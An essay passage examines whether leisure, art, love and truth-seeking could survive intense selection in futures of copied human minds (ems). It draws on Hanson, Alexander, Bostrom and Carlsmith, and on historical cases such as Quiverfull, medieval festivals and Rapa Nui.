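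Human children also often reject their parents' way of life. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, an American Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. If they began as 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would make up about half of it within three generations. But the movement's own writers admit that about 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church. If Quiverfull lost children at that rate, an average of only 1.6 of each couple's eight children would stay, too few to replace their parents.

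A copy begins with the same tastes as the original. This could protect art if every emulated mind liked art and nothing later changed those tastes. Bostrom considers this but thinks the protection would fail, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Their copies would come to outnumber the others even if every copy were perfect.

In his recent work on "cultural drift", Hanson assumes that selection was fairly effective among the poor. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his view that there were once hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, whereas today a single elite culture dominates the world and cultures hardly ever die. In *Dreamtime Drift*, he writes that he had given too little thought to how painful a return to strong selection might be. If selection kept poor cultures well adapted, their festivals probably lasted because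 they were useful. However, badly timed festivals survived in Mexico, which suggests that selection was often weaker than Hanson supposes.

Hanson also expects some erosion. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he told its author that people would very likely discard truth-seeking, which he holds sacred, if innovation declined and Malthusian pressure returned. The author doubts this, considering truth-seeking useful enough to keep.

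### Minds that want different things

The people in the historical record had unedited minds, and nearly all of them wanted rest and company. *Alexander on Age of Em* quotes Alexander's prediction that employers would have ems "lobotomized and drugged" until they could no more fall in love than a car could. Hanson replies that Alexander shares foragers' preference for leisure over work, and so cannot see work-focused people as human. That may be a fair point about whether such lives have value, but it does not show that love and leisure would survive.

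Hanson's scenario assumes that human-level intelligence is too complex to understand well, and so hard to redesign. *Book review* (2016), on the blog Bayesian Investor, calls this one of the book's most uncertain assumptions and notes that the book leaves out later eras in which stranger minds may dominate. Bostrom describes uploads that hire outside modules for arithmetic, language and decision-making, until perhaps nothing conscious remains. The human record is relevant only until such changes begin, and it cannot show when they would begin.

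In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay treats as one. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than an agreement would, as in an arms race. Rival potlatch chiefs who burned their fish oil faced this problem. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases because everyone has a reason to want an agreement.

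In the second, some competitors win because of what they value. Carlsmith's example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would reject any agreement to slow down because it would deprive them of the only thing they want. Medieval holidays were easier to maintain because most people liked having them. An em that wanted only to work and make copies would gain nothing from a holiday, and historians have no record of a village where everyone had such values.

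Carlsmith leaves open that a world of locusts might have some value, since locusts would probably have to be intelligent, and consciousness or cooperation may come with intelligence. But he warns that two things that usually go together tend to separate under strong pressure for only one of them. Among the Agta, good storytellers tended to have more children, but the pressure on the Agta was much weaker than copying would allow.

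To stop locusts, a government might have to limit reproduction, growth or technology, and Carlsmith worries that this much control could lead to tyranny. Distance might protect other ways of life instead, as it may have done on Rapa Nui. One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that defenders in space would mostly have the advantage. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this, and we can't learn from the history of islands who would win a war between star systems.
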